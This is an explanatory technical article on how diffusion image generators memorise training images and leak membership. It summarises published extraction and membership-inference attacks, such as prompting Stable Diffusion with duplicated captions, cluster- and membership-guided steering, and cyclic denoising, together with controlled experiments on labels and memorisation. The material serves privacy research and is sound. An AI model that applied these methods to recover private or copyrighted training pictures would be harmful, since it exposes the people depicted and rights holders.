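# Memorisation and membership leakage in text-conditioned and unconditional diffusion models

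## How image generators are trained with and without text, and how leakage is measured

A diffusion model is a machine-learning system that generates an image by starting from a grid of random values and removing noise over many small steps. An unconditional model learns from images alone and produces pictures that resemble them. A conditional model also receives a label ("dog") or a written caption with each training image, so that a user can later ask for a particular picture with a prompt. Stable Diffusion, Imagen and DALL-E, the text-to-image generators that popularised the technique, are all conditional.

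Image generators learn from millions of pictures, some of them private or under copyright, and occasionally reproduce one. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that prompting Stable Diffusion with "Ann Graham Lotz" produced a nearly exact copy of a portrait of her from the training set. A model can also leak information when its behaviour on a picture reveals that the picture was in its training set. Text could plausibly make either kind of leak worse, since a caption points the network towards one picture among millions. Whether it does depends a good deal on what is being compared, and understanding the comparisons requires some knowledge of how these models work.

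### Adding noise and learning to take it away

Training begins by spoiling a picture. Call the training image x_0. The training program picks a timestep t between 0 and T (T is usually 1,000), draws a noise value ε for every pixel from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and mixes the two:

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

A fixed schedule lowers a_t from 1 at t = 0, where the picture is intact, to 0 at t = T, where only noise remains. At a_t = 0.64, the mixture is 0.8 times the picture plus 0.6 times the noise. A pixel with value 0.5 and a noise value of −1 becomes 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

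The network receives x_t and t and outputs a prediction of the noise, ε_θ(x_t, t), where θ stands for the network's weights. The denoising loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over images, timesteps and noise draws:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

If the network predicts −0.9 for the pixel above, that pixel adds 0.01 to the loss. Training repeats this millions of times, adjusting the weights slightly each time to reduce the loss, and never requires the network to produce a finished picture.

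Many different pictures could lie behind the same noisy one. The prediction that minimises the loss is therefore an average over all the noise that could have produced x_t, as Lai, Song and colleagues explain in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), and at high noise levels the picture that this average implies is a blur. So generation proceeds in small steps. The sampler starts from pure noise at t = T, asks the network for its noise prediction, and solves the mixing formula for the clean image:

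estimate of x_0 = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε_θ) / √a_t

For the pixel above, this gives (−0.2 + 0.54) / 0.8 = 0.425, close to the true 0.5. The sampler then mixes this estimate with the predicted noise again, using the slightly larger a_t of the previous timestep, and repeats the operation on the result. *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?* (Duan, Kong and colleagues, 2023) bases an attack on this deterministic form of the step. The original sampler also adds a little fresh noise each time and typically needs about 1,000 steps. Early steps settle the picture's layout and later ones fill in detail. Each run starts from different noise, so different runs normally produce different pictures. If they keep producing the same one, the model has probably memorised it.

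Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) show in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* that the best possible denoiser for a finite training set can only reproduce the images in it.

### How a caption enters the network

Stable Diffusion follows a design that *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced to save computation. A separate network, the autoencoder, first compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers called a latent. All the noising and denoising happens on latents, so x_0 above now stands for the latent, and the autoencoder turns the final result back into pixels.

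The denoising network is usually a U-Net. Its layers shrink the grid in steps and then enlarge it again, and shortcut connections carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. Newer systems such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 use a transformer, the architecture behind language models, which cuts the latent into patches and processes them as a sequence. Most experiments on leakage use U-Nets.

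A caption takes two steps to get in. A text encoder first turns it into a list of vectors, roughly one for each word. Cross-attention layers inside the U-Net then let every location in the image draw on that list:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The queries Q come from the image features, the keys K and values V come from the caption vectors, and d is the length of a key. Each image location compares its query with every word's key, the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the location receives the weighted mix of the words' values. With the caption "a red fox in snow", the region where an animal is forming can put most of its weight on "fox". According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), Stable Diffusion interleaves these layers with the rest of the U-Net at several resolutions, and the U-Net has about 860 million parameters,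 compared with 123 million for the text encoder. The timestep enters separately, through the residual blocks, which are the U-Net's basic processing units (*Generative Models*, 2026).

An unconditional model has no text-conditioning components. The loss for a conditional model differs only in the prediction, which becomes ε_θ(x_t, t, c), where c is the encoded caption.

Training adds noise to the image but leaves the caption clean at every timestep t. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds its attack on this difference. It also matters for memorisation, because when t is high, the caption is nearly the only usable information about which training image is under the noise. The fewer images share a caption or label, the more precisely it identifies one of them. A class label in CIFAR-10, a standard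 set of 50,000 tiny training images in ten classes, fits 5,000 images, whereas a caption scraped from the web may fit exactly one. For this reason, *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (2026) warns that findings about unconditional or class-conditional models may not carry over to models in which every image has its own condition.

### One network, two predictions

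Plain conditional sampling often follows the prompt only loosely. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) proposed the remedy that text-to-image systems now commonly use. Training replaces the caption with an empty one for a random fraction of examples (typically 0.1, according to Lai and colleagues), so the same network learns to predict noise with and without a caption. Ho and Salimans note that one could train two separate networks instead, but they chose one because it is simpler and adds no parameters.

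At each sampling step the network runs twice on the same noisy image, and the sampler combines the results:

ε_guided = ε(x, empty) + s · (ε(x, caption) − ε(x, empty))

The difference in the parentheses is the caption shift, the change that the caption makes to the prediction. The guidance scale s multiplies this shift. At s = 0 the caption has no effect, at s = 1 the formula returns the conditional prediction, and above 1 it goes past that prediction in the direction of the caption shift. The scale is not used in training, and its effect on copying has to be measured by experiment.

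Papers write the guidance formula in different ways, which often causes confusion. One form is ε(x, empty) + s · (ε(x, caption) − ε(x, empty)). Ho and Salimans use (1 + w) · ε(x, caption) − w · ε(x, empty), which is the same expression with s = 1 + w. For example, if the empty-prompt prediction for a pixel is 0.2 and the captioned one is 0.5, s = 3 gives 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1 in the first form, and w = 2 gives 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.1 in the second. The meaning of w also varies between papers. In *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025), w = 1 means no guidance, so w there equals s, while in Ho and Salimans's notation w = 1 doubles the shift from the empty-prompt prediction to the captioned one.

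The network also gets far less training with an empty prompt than with captions. If the training program drops captions a tenth of the time, then over 100 passes through the data it uses each image about 90 times with its caption and about 10 times without.

### What counts as a leak, and what the attacker holds

The most obvious leak is a generated image that copies a training image. Under a common rule, which Gu and colleagues take from earlier work by Yoon and colleagues, a generated image is a copy if its pixel-by-pixel distance to the nearest training image is less than one third of its distance to the second nearest. For example, an image at distances 0.05 and 0.20 from its two nearest training images counts as a copy, but one at 0.05 and 0.06 does not. The memorisation ratio is the share of generated images that meet such a rule.

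Nasr and colleagues tried a strict maximum distance of 0.05 on CIFAR-10, but nearly all the images it flagged were blue skies or green landscapes, which were close to many training images without copying any. A relative rule excludes these images by comparing the distances to the nearest and second-nearest training images. The one-third threshold for this ratio is an empirical choice that agrees with human judgement of what looks like a copy. The rule misses copies of a picture that appears twice in the training set, because an exact copy is equally close to both versions and the ratio is close to 1. For large photographs, Nasr and colleagues use a strict fixed limit. When they asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, the result was plainly Obama, but it was far from every training image and so did not count as a copy.

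Counting copies this way requires the training set, so it is a measurement for researchers rather than an attack. In an extraction attack, an outsider recovers training images without already having them, using only the model's output. The attacker generates many images and picks out those that look memorised, for instance because they recur across runs. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker also knows the captions of some training images, which they describe as the worst case for privacy. An unconditional model takes no captions, so the attacker cannot target particular images. Prompts therefore help with extraction even if the two models have memorised equally much.

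In membership inference, an attacker who already has an image tries to determine whether the model was trained on it. The usual test, which Duan and colleagues follow, splits a dataset randomly into two halves, trains the model on one, and measures how well the attack tells the halves apart. The simplest attack adds noise to the image and measures the model's denoising loss, which should be lower for training images.

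*Adaptive Diffusion Freezing* (2026) classifies attacks as black-box, gray-box or white-box according to the attacker's access, which determines what the attacker can measure. A black-box attacker gets only generated images. Qi and colleagues work under this restriction, rewording the candidate's caption in various ways and checking how closely the resulting images still resemble the candidate. A gray-box attacker can obtain noise predictions but not the weights. In *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference* (2026), Cha, Murata and colleagues give their attacker this access with a free choice of noisy input, timestep and caption, which is enough to compute the denoising loss. A white-box attacker has the weights and can also compute gradients, the directions in which training would move them. Not all papers use these labels the same way. Nasr and colleagues recognise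 only black-box and white-box attackers, so they call their loss-based attacks white-box, although noise predictions are the only output these attacks use from the target model.

Two features of the test can make an attack look more effective than it is. Many evaluations fine-tune a finished model (train it further) on a small set of new pictures, and Qi and colleagues argue that such a model memorises the new pictures far more strongly than its original training data. Other evaluations draw members and non-members from different collections, so an attack can do well by recognising which collection a picture comes from. Qi and colleagues cite one that took members from LAION, the web-scraped collection used to train Stable Diffusion, and non-members from COCO, a set of photographs with a different style of caption.

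### Scoring an attack

An attack gives every candidate a score, and two numbers usually summarise how well the scores separate members from non-members. AUC is the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. TPR at 1% FPR (true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate) is the share of members the attack identifies when its threshold is set to misclassify 1% of non-members as members, and random guessing would give 1%.

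AUC and the true-positive rate (TPR) at a low false-positive rate can rank attacks differently. Suppose an attack is tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and it ranks 200 members above everyone else while placing the other 800 at random among the non-members. Its AUC is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. At a threshold that admits 10 non-members, a false-positive rate of 1%, it catches the 200 clear members and about 8 others, for a TPR of 20.8%. A second attack recognises only non-members. It ranks 400 of them below everyone else and mixes the remaining 600 at random with the 1,000 members, so its AUC is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. At the same false-positive rate, it catches only about 17 members, or 1.7%, so the first attack is the greater privacy risk despite its lower AUC.

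*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) reports this pattern in an ordinary image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. An attack that labels low-loss images as members was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable. On the 1% with the highest loss, which it labelled non-members, it was always right. The attack was therefore good at detecting non-members but could not reliably identify members. Partly for this reason, *LeakBoost* (2026) treats TPR at low false-positive rates as the main result and AUC as a supplement.

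Diffusion models show the same gap between the measures. Cha and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on captioned Pokémon pictures and ran several published attacks on it. PIA, which tests how accurately the model recovers a known noise pattern, had an AUC of 0.546. CLiD, which compares the loss under the true caption with the loss under shortened or empty ones, had an AUC of 0.686 in its simpler variant. At 1% FPR, PIA caught 2.9% of the 416 members and CLiD caught 2.6%, or about 12 pictures against 11, so CLiD's much higher AUC brought no gain at that rate. These results are also uncertain because 1% of the 417 non-members is only about four pictures. The choice of FPR matters too, because random guessing catches 5% of members at 5% FPR, the rate Cha and colleagues use to report TPR for a model they did not fine-tune.

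### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

The effect of text on memorisation can be measured by training two models, one with labels or captions and one without, and comparing them. Only this design shows how much a model would have copied had it been trained without text. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) uses a similar design on CIFAR-10, retraining a model from scratch for different numbers of classes. Each version was trained on 100 million image presentations, about 2,000 passes over the data, so that only the labels differed. Nasr and colleagues estimate that training a single large model costs millions of dollars, so the design has mostly been used on small images.

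Running one trained model with and without the caption takes much less compute than training a separate model without text. Cha and colleagues use the same noisy image and the same noise under every caption, so any difference in the prediction comes from the text. This method doesn't provide a true unconditional model, because the empty-prompt prediction comes from weights that were also trained with captions, and the empty prompt has had perhaps a tenth as much training. A gap between the two predictions might mean that the caption helps the network recall a particular image, or only that the network is worse at denoising without a caption. Comparing the gap for members with the gap for non-members removes much of the ambiguity, since a general weakness at the empty prompt widens both gaps.

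Another test varies only the guidance scale s while keeping the model and prompt fixed, as *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* does with a generator of three-dimensional objects. The weights stay the same, so a change in the number of copies reflects the sampler and not what the network has stored. An attacker who can query the network directly therefore gets the same noise predictions whatever scale the service uses to generate images. A low copy rate at s = 0 is also weak evidence about unconditional models, because the network still learned from captions.

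These comparisons are fair only if dataset size, passes over the data and duplicate images are equal, because each can hide the effect of text. Gu and colleagues trained an unconditional model on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found no copies with the full 50,000 images, almost none with 10,000, and a noticeable share with 5,000. When they cut the set to 1,000 images and trained for ten times as many passes, over 90% of outputs were copies. Size and passes are easy to confuse because halving the dataset at a fixed number of training steps doubles the number of passes over it. Running one model with and without captions keeps all three factors equal, but they need controlling again when comparing its caption gap with another model's.

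If an image appears a hundred times in the training set, the model trains on it a hundred times as often as on an image that appears once. A caption that seems to cause copying may therefore just belong to a heavily duplicated image. Duplicates also make membership ambiguous, because an image held out of training may have an identical copy in the training set. Nasr and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 images hardest to classify as members or non-members were all duplicates.

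## Extracting training images from Stable Diffusion and from models without prompts

An image generator trained on millions of pictures rarely repeats one by accident, so an attacker needs some idea of where to look. In the best-known extraction attack, Nasr and colleagues expected pictures that recur many times in Stable Diffusion's training set to be far easier to recover than pictures that appear once, so they used the captions of the recurring pictures as prompts. They also searched for copies of training images in the output of small unconditional models trained on CIFAR-10, which take no prompts.

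### Prompting Stable Diffusion with its own captions

Stable Diffusion was trained on 160 million images, too many to compare pair by pair at full size. Carlini and colleagues therefore used CLIP, a network that turns a picture into a list of 512 numbers, and treated two pictures as near-duplicates if their lists were very similar. They then generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most-duplicated examples, 175 million in all.

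To spot copies of training images without consulting the training set, the researchers linked any two of a caption's 500 outputs that were nearly identical, and flagged the caption if at least ten outputs were all linked to one another. Ordinary pixel distance gave false alarms, such as when many outputs shared a grey background, so they cut each image into 16 tiles and used the largest distance between corresponding tiles.

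They then compared the flagged images with the training set and found 94 within a distance of 0.15 of a training image. They found 13 more by inspecting the top 1,000 candidates by eye. The paper gives the total as 109, although the sum is 107. The ranking placed 50 memorised images ahead of the first false alarm. Photographs of a recognisable person made up 58% of the extracted images.

Most of the extracted pictures had at least 100 near-copies in the training set, but that figure overstates the duplication needed because the search covered only heavily duplicated pictures. Nasr and colleagues also prompted for the pictures that were least like their neighbours in the training set. They extracted none of the 10,000 most unusual pictures from Stable Diffusion, but three of the 500 most unusual from Imagen, a larger Google model. Each of those three appeared only once in the training data.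 Duplication therefore makes extraction much easier but isn't necessary.

### Searching a million images made without a prompt

For CIFAR-10, Nasr and colleagues trained 16 unconditional models, each on a random half of the 50,000 images. They generated 65,536 images from each model, or 1,048,576 in total, and compared every one with the training set. A fixed distance limit had failed on blue skies, so they scored each output relative to its surroundings:

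score = (distance to the nearest training image) / (0.5 × average distance to the 50 nearest)

If the nearest training image is at a distance of 0.07 from a generated image and the 50 nearest are at an average distance of 0.2, the score is 0.7, which suggests a copy. A generated image of a blue sky that is 0.06 from its nearest neighbour and about 0.06 from the others scores 2. The search found 1,280 distinct training images.

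Pooling 16 models also raises the number of extracted images, because each was trained separately on a different half of the data and could memorise different images. Two published models, each trained on the full dataset, yielded 232 and 301 images from a million samples per model.

Duplicates explain only part of this copying. When the researchers removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and repeated the procedure, they still found 986 copied images, 23% fewer than before. Repeated training on the same images is a more likely cause of the rest. OpenAI trained its published CIFAR-10 model on 64 million image presentations, nearly 1,300 passes over the dataset.

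### Why the two yields cannot be compared

| | Stable Diffusion | CIFAR-10 models |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 160 million | 50,000 (25,000 per model) |
| Models attacked | 1, with captions | 16, without |
| Images generated | 175 million | 1,048,576 |
| Sign of a copy | Ten or more near-identical outputs from one caption, then a distance of at most 0.15 | Nearest training image unusually close compared with the next ones |
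| Distinct images recovered | 94 | 1,280 |
| Yield per generated image | 1 in 1.9 million | 1 in 819 |
| Yield per training image | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 39 |

The models without text yielded about 2,300 times as many training pictures per generated image as Stable Diffusion, and 44,000 times as many per training image. These ratios don't show that captions protect against extraction, because the models also differed in training set size and number of passes. Stable Diffusion's training set was 3,200 times larger, and giving each picture as many passes as OpenAI's CIFAR-10 model did would have taken about 205 billion presentations, far more than Stable Diffusion received. Gu and colleagues found that copying decreases as the training set grows, even without text.

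The Stable Diffusion attack used only captions of the most-duplicated training images as prompts, while the CIFAR-10 samples were random. The Stable Diffusion attack also generated 500 images per caption, so it could have recovered at most one training image per 500 generated.

### The prompt as a key

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIDE*, give a formula that helps to explain what a prompt contributes. If p_i is the chance that one generated image copies training image i, the expected number of distinct training images among N samples is

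Σ_i [1 − (1 − p_i)^N]

If a model generates a picture once in a million samples on average, an attacker who generates 500 images has a 0.05% chance of seeing it, and one who generates a million has a 63% chance. A caption can change p_i, the probability of generating a particular picture. Nasr and colleagues' test required at least ten matching outputs out of 500, so every caption they flagged produced the same picture in at least 2% of its samples.

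According to *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025), the conditional prediction for a memorised picture is already accurate at the start of sampling, when the input is almost pure noise. The empty-prompt prediction is then close to the average of the training data. The caption shift, which is the difference between the two predictions, therefore points towards the memorised picture from the start.

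Unconditional models take no prompt, but an attacker can give them part of an image instead. Nasr and colleagues hid the left half of 100 CIFAR-10 images and had unconditional models fill in each one 5,000 times. They kept the ten results ranked highest by a membership score. The reconstructions were much closer to the original when the model had been trained on that image. The attack requires half of the image, but it shows that a model without text conditioning can hold recoverable detail about a particular training image.

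### Making labels for a model that has none

Chen and colleagues build a substitute for the prompt out of the model's own output. Their attacker has the model's weights and proceeds as follows:

1. Generate a large set of images from the target model.
2. Convert them to feature vectors with a separate, pre-trained network and sort them into 100 clusters.
3. Discard loose clusters and label each remaining image with its cluster.
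4. Train a classifier to recognise the cluster of an image at any level of noise.
5. Generate new images, choosing a cluster c at random each time and using the classifier to steer towards it.

The steering changes the noise prediction at every step:

ε_steered = ε_θ(x_t, t) − λ · √(1 − a_t) · ∇ log p(c | x_t)

Here p(c | x_t) is the classifier's estimated probability that the noisy image x_t belongs to cluster c, the gradient ∇ is the change to the image that would raise this probability fastest, and λ sets the strength of that change. Training such a classifier for Stable Diffusion takes a lot of compute, so the attacker instead adds a small set of trainable weights to the model and fine-tunes them on the cluster labels.

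On CIFAR-10, the researchers generated 10,000 images with each method and counted matches in their strictest similarity band. Plain sampling gave 51 matches to 42 distinct training images, and steering by cluster gave 261 matches to 76, so most of the extra matches were repeats. With a model trained on 25,000 celebrity faces, 50,000 plain samples gave no close matches, while 50,000 steered samples gave 15.

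The CIFAR-10 matches are looser than one would expect from the word "extraction". Their strictest band covers relative distances from 1.35 to 1.4, whereas a later attack using the same kind of score accepts only values below 0.9. The paper also claims to outperform attacks on conditional models, but its "conditional" baseline steers sampling with an ordinary classifier. The comparison is therefore between two ways of steering and doesn't show how much a model trained with labels would have memorised.

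Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem about why labels should increase memorisation. They place a very narrow bell curve on each training image and measure how far the model's output distribution is from this set of spikes, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. A smaller gap counts as more memorisation. Let p be the distribution of all the data and p_i the distribution of images with label i. As the number of images grows and the curves narrow, the gap for a model of label i minus the gap for a model of everything approaches

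−KL(p_i ‖ p) ≤ 0

If two equally common labels never overlap, p is half of p_i wherever label i occurs, so the gap shrinks by log 2, about 0.69.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfect match between each model and its target distribution. Such a model has generalised, and its gap is smaller only because it covers a narrower range of images. The paper also uses the theory to explain memorisation under random labels, but random labels split the data into groups with the same distribution, so p_i = p and the predicted difference is zero.

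### Steering towards images that look like members

*MGE* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the attack with the 0.9 limit. It keeps the steering formula but replaces the cluster classifier with a membership test computed from the target model. At selected steps, the attack estimates the finished image and runs PIA, which tests how accurately the model recovers a known noise pattern. It then steers sampling to make the image look more like a member. On its own, this produced images that passed the membership test but were not copies, so the attack averages the signal over four altered versions of each image.

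Mei and colleagues generated 131,072 images from a CIFAR-10 model and recovered 141 distinct training images, compared with 55 using the original sampler and 96 using their reproduction of Chen and colleagues' method. This result depends heavily on tuning the steering strength, which was set to 70. A strength of 60 recovered 70 images and a strength of 80 recovered 58, not far above the original sampler. The advantage was more convincing on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where three runs with different random seeds recovered 358, 346 and 351 images, compared with 129 using the original sampler.

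Steering also helps extract images from text-to-image models. Mei and colleagues generated 250,000 images from the captions of the 500 most-duplicated pictures and recovered 27 pictures from Stable Diffusion v1.5, compared with 7 for the original sampler.

### How easily each picture comes out

*Quantifying the Ease of Reproducing Training Data in Unconditional Diffusion Models* (Hasegawa and Yasuda, 2025) measures how easily an unconditional model reproduces a particular training image, without generating millions of samples. In deterministic sampling, each starting noise leads to exactly one image, and the process can run in reverse. Every training image therefore corresponds to a region of starting noise that leads to it or to a very similar image. The larger the region, the more often random sampling will land in it.

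To estimate its size, Hasegawa and Yasuda place 100 points around the training image at a small fixed distance, each in a different direction. They run the process from picture to noise in 1,000 steps and record how far the points move from the centre at each step, resetting them to the original distance before the next. The product of all the stretch factors is the volume growth rate:

growth = ∏_t ∏_k ‖x_{t+1}^(k) − x_{t+1}^(0)‖ / ‖x_t^(k) − x_t^(0)‖

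where x^(0) is the centre, x^(k) is the k-th surrounding point, and t is the step.

They first tested it on a model deliberately overfitted to 64 CIFAR-10 images and their mirror images. The average growth was e^594 for those images and e^373 for images outside the training set. Spread over 100 directions, this is a stretch of about 380 times per direction for the training images and 42 times for the others. They then trained a normal model on all of CIFAR-10 and measured the 1,280 images that Nasr and colleagues had recovered. Average growth was higher for these images than for images that had not been recovered, and the difference was significant at the 1% level.

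Nasr and colleagues' list came from other models, so some pictures seem likely to be copied by any model trained on them. Their own comparison with a GAN, an older type of image generator, also suggests this. The GAN reproduced 361 CIFAR-10 images, 244 of which were among the 1,280, where chance would predict about ten.

The measure requires the training image, so it suits a developer checking for risky pictures but not an outsider trying to extract them. It also gave high scores to some images that nobody had recovered, often plain ones with a single colour or a small object on a simple background. A large region of starting noise may mean that the model has memorised a picture, or only that it generates many pictures like it.

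### Noising and denoising the same image thousands of times

Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, find candidate memorised images without using captions or training images. They start from any picture or from pure noise, add noise up to a chosen fraction γ of the schedule, denoise back to a clean image, and repeat the process on the result for 10,000 cycles. An image is a candidate if it stays nearly identical from one cycle to the next for hundreds of cycles. The attacker must control the sampler's noise level, which an ordinary image-generation service does not allow.

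The noise level, γ, determines which images appear. In Stable Diffusion v1.4 with an empty prompt, low values of γ produced blank images or moving stripes, and medium values produced logos and "image unavailable" placeholders. At γ = 0.86, one run settled on a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 cycles, then moved to a room with a white couch and stayed there for about as long. Reverse image search traced both to templates that online shops use to display different artworks. Somepalli and colleagues had already matched both scenes to duplicated training images. In an unconditional CIFAR-10 model, a run settled on a car from Nasr and colleagues' list and later on its mirror image.

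Sharma and Martiniani don't report how many memorised images their method finds or estimate what share of the total that is, so the method can't be ranked against the other attacks by yield.

### Do unconditional models store less, or are they harder to search?

Steering by cluster or by membership score leaves the original weights of the CIFAR-10 models unchanged, and the guidance comes from the target model's own outputs or predictions. Any training images it recovers beyond those found by plain sampling must therefore already have been recoverable from the model, so searches without a prompt undercount what unconditional models have memorised. Steering also raised the yield from Stable Diffusion, so the counts for text-to-image models are lower bounds too. These attacks do not show which kind of model memorises more, because none of them compares two models that differ only in whether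 they were trained with text.

Sharma and Martiniani tested more directly what a caption adds by removing it partway through. They ran the cycles until the images settled, using the captions of five pictures that Stable Diffusion is known to have memorised, then continued for 1,000 cycles without the caption, with five runs per picture. The image lasted to the end in four of the five runs for each of two pictures, the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz and one of the musician Prince. It lasted in one run for a picture of Aretha Franklin, and in none for a picture from a story about Netflix or one of the footballer Freddy Adu.

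The Lotz and Prince pictures can thus persist without text once sampling has reached them, so the caption is needed mainly to reach them. The Netflix and Adu pictures needed the caption to persist, at least at the single noise level tested. However, the empty prompt only approximates an unconditional model, and one trained separately might have kept different pictures.

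## Adding labels, even random ones, to a small image model

Training on small images takes little enough compute that researchers can train a real unconditional model instead of approximating one with an empty prompt. Gu and colleagues trained models with and without labels on the same CIFAR-10 pictures, with the same settings and number of passes, so any difference in copying comes from the labels. Working out what a perfectly trained model would do in each case helps show why labels might matter.

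### What a perfectly trained model would predict

First rescale the noisy image. Dividing x_t by √a_t gives

x = x_0 + σ · ε, where σ = √((1 − a_t) / a_t)

The noise level σ is 0 for a clean image and 1 at a_t = 0.5, and it grows without limit as a_t approaches 0. Predicting the noise is the same task as predicting the clean image, because subtracting σ times the noise from x leaves x_0. D denotes the predicted clean image.

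Suppose the training set holds N images, x_1 to x_N. Any of them could lie behind the noisy image x, but those close to x are likelier. The likelihood of image n is proportional to

w_n = exp(−‖x − x_n‖² / 2σ²)

The expected squared error at x is then proportional to Σ_n w_n ‖D − x_n‖². Its derivative with respect to D is 2 Σ_n w_n (D − x_n), and setting this to zero gives the best possible prediction:

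D*(x) = Σ_n w_n x_n / Σ_n w_n

The best prediction is an average of the training images, weighted by how close each one is to the noisy image x. For example, if the training images are two points on a line, −1 and +1, and x = 0.2 with σ = 1, then +1 has weight exp(−0.8²/2) = 0.726 and −1 has weight exp(−1.2²/2) = 0.487. The best prediction is (0.726 − 0.487) / (0.726 + 0.487), or about 0.20, which is neither training image.

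The compromise disappears as the noise falls. For the same point, D* is 0.66 at σ = 0.5 and 0.9999 at σ = 0.2. If the nearest training image is at distance d_1 and the second nearest at d_2, the second's weight divided by the nearest's is exp(−(d_2² − d_1²) / 2σ²), which goes to zero as σ does. The last sampling step therefore lands on the nearest training image, whatever the starting noise. Gu and colleagues prove this for the deterministic sampler and for the one that adds fresh noise at each step.

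With labels, the derivation is the same except that the sum covers only the images that carry the given label c:

D*(x, c) = Σ_{n: c_n = c} w_n x_n / Σ_{n: c_n = c} w_n

If the image at +1 has a label of its own, only one term is left, the weights cancel, and the best prediction is exactly 1 at every noise level. The network could then predict the image from the label alone, without using the noisy image. Its first step from pure noise would already point towards the finished picture, as happens in Stable Diffusion with prompts whose pictures it has memorised.

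The best possible model copies with or without labels, so labels can affect copying only by changing how close a real network gets to that optimum. A network of limited size, trained for a limited time, learns a smoothed version of D*, and the smoothing lets it produce new pictures. Labels also change the lowest attainable loss. In the two-point example, even the perfect unconditional denoiser has an expected squared error of 1 − 0.197², or about 0.96, because the noisy input doesn't determine the original image. With unique labels, the error can fall to zero.

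### True labels, random labels and one shared label

Gu and colleagues trained a U-Net with two residual blocks at each resolution for 40,000 passes over the training set, ten times the usual number. The conditional version has one extra layer, which turns the label into a vector. They generated 10,000 images from each model and counted those that met the one-third rule as copies. The figures below are the highest memorisation ratio each model reached during training.

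| Training images | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 92.1% | 60.9% | 34.6% | 17.1% | 9.0% |
| True labels (10 classes) | 96.6% | 79.5% | 55.6% | 37.6% | 23.0% |
| A unique label for each image | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

To compare such rows, Gu and colleagues define effective model memorisation (EMM) as the largest training set at which at least 90% of a model's outputs are copies. Interpolating between the columns gives an EMM of roughly 1,100 images without labels and 1,400 with true labels. With unique labels, it is above 5,000.

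Interpolating between the unlabelled results in the table suggests that adding the ten true labels increased copying about as much as removing 27 to 30% of the training set. The labelled model trained on 5,000 images copies about as often as an unlabelled model trained on 3,700 would, and the estimates for 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 images are similar. If the labelled model had behaved like ten separate models, each trained on 500 of the 5,000 images, the ratio would have been above 90% instead of 23%. The classes share nearly all of the network's weights, which probably explains most of the difference.

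Gu and colleagues first thought that true labels increase copying because they give the model extra information about the pictures. To test this, they replaced the true labels with random ones, so pictures in the same class could show unrelated things. Copying stayed at about the same level. The true labels did give better images by the usual measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures.

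The next experiment varied the number of random labels. With a single label shared by all images, the model copied about as often as the unconditional one, so the extra layer for labels isn't the cause. With 5,000 training images, the share of generated images that were copies rose from about 10% with one label to over 90% with 1,000. On 2,000 images from FFHQ, a collection of face photographs that has no classes of its own, it rose from about 20% with one label to over 90% with 400. Both datasets had about five images per label when copying reached 90%.

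### Unique labels on the whole of CIFAR-10

Gu and colleagues saw the largest effect when they gave each of the 50,000 training images its own label. They trained EDM, a standard high-quality diffusion model, for 12,000 passes over the data, and more than 65% of the images it generated were copies. The same model without labels produced no copies at any point in training.

The unconditional model may well have memorised a few images even though none turned up in 10,000 samples. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini and colleagues found a few hundred distinct copies among a million samples from models trained on the full dataset, which would be two or three in 10,000, though they used a different distance rule. A few memorised images would hardly affect a comparison with 65%.

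The length of training matters more. Twelve thousand passes over the training data is three times the standard recipe for this model, about nine times what OpenAI used for its published CIFAR-10 model, and far more than Stable Diffusion received. Gu and colleagues don't claim that 65% of generated images would be copies if a model with unique labels were trained for an ordinary length of time.

Gu and colleagues also switched off data augmentation, the random flips and small distortions that training programs usually apply to each image. They did this because a pixel-by-pixel comparison would not detect a mirrored copy, but it probably also made copying easier, since the network saw the same picture on every pass. In *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, Pu, Zeng and colleagues tested augmentation by turning each training object through a random quarter-turn. The model took longer to reach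 the same quality, but memorised less once it got there. Both of Gu and colleagues' models were trained without augmentation, so the comparison between them is fair, but the absolute ratios are likely to be higher than in normal use.

### What a random label can do

A random label carries no information about what a picture shows. If copying came from the model learning what dogs or ships look like, random labels should have had no effect. The theorem by Chen and colleagues also predicts that random labels make no difference.

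A random label still carries information about which training image is under the noise. Identifying one image among 5,000 takes about 12.3 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Ten equally common labels supply 3.3 bits, whether they are true or random. A thousand labels supply 10 bits, which leaves five candidates, and a unique label supplies all 12.3. This fits the finding that the number of labels affects memorisation much more than their meaning does.

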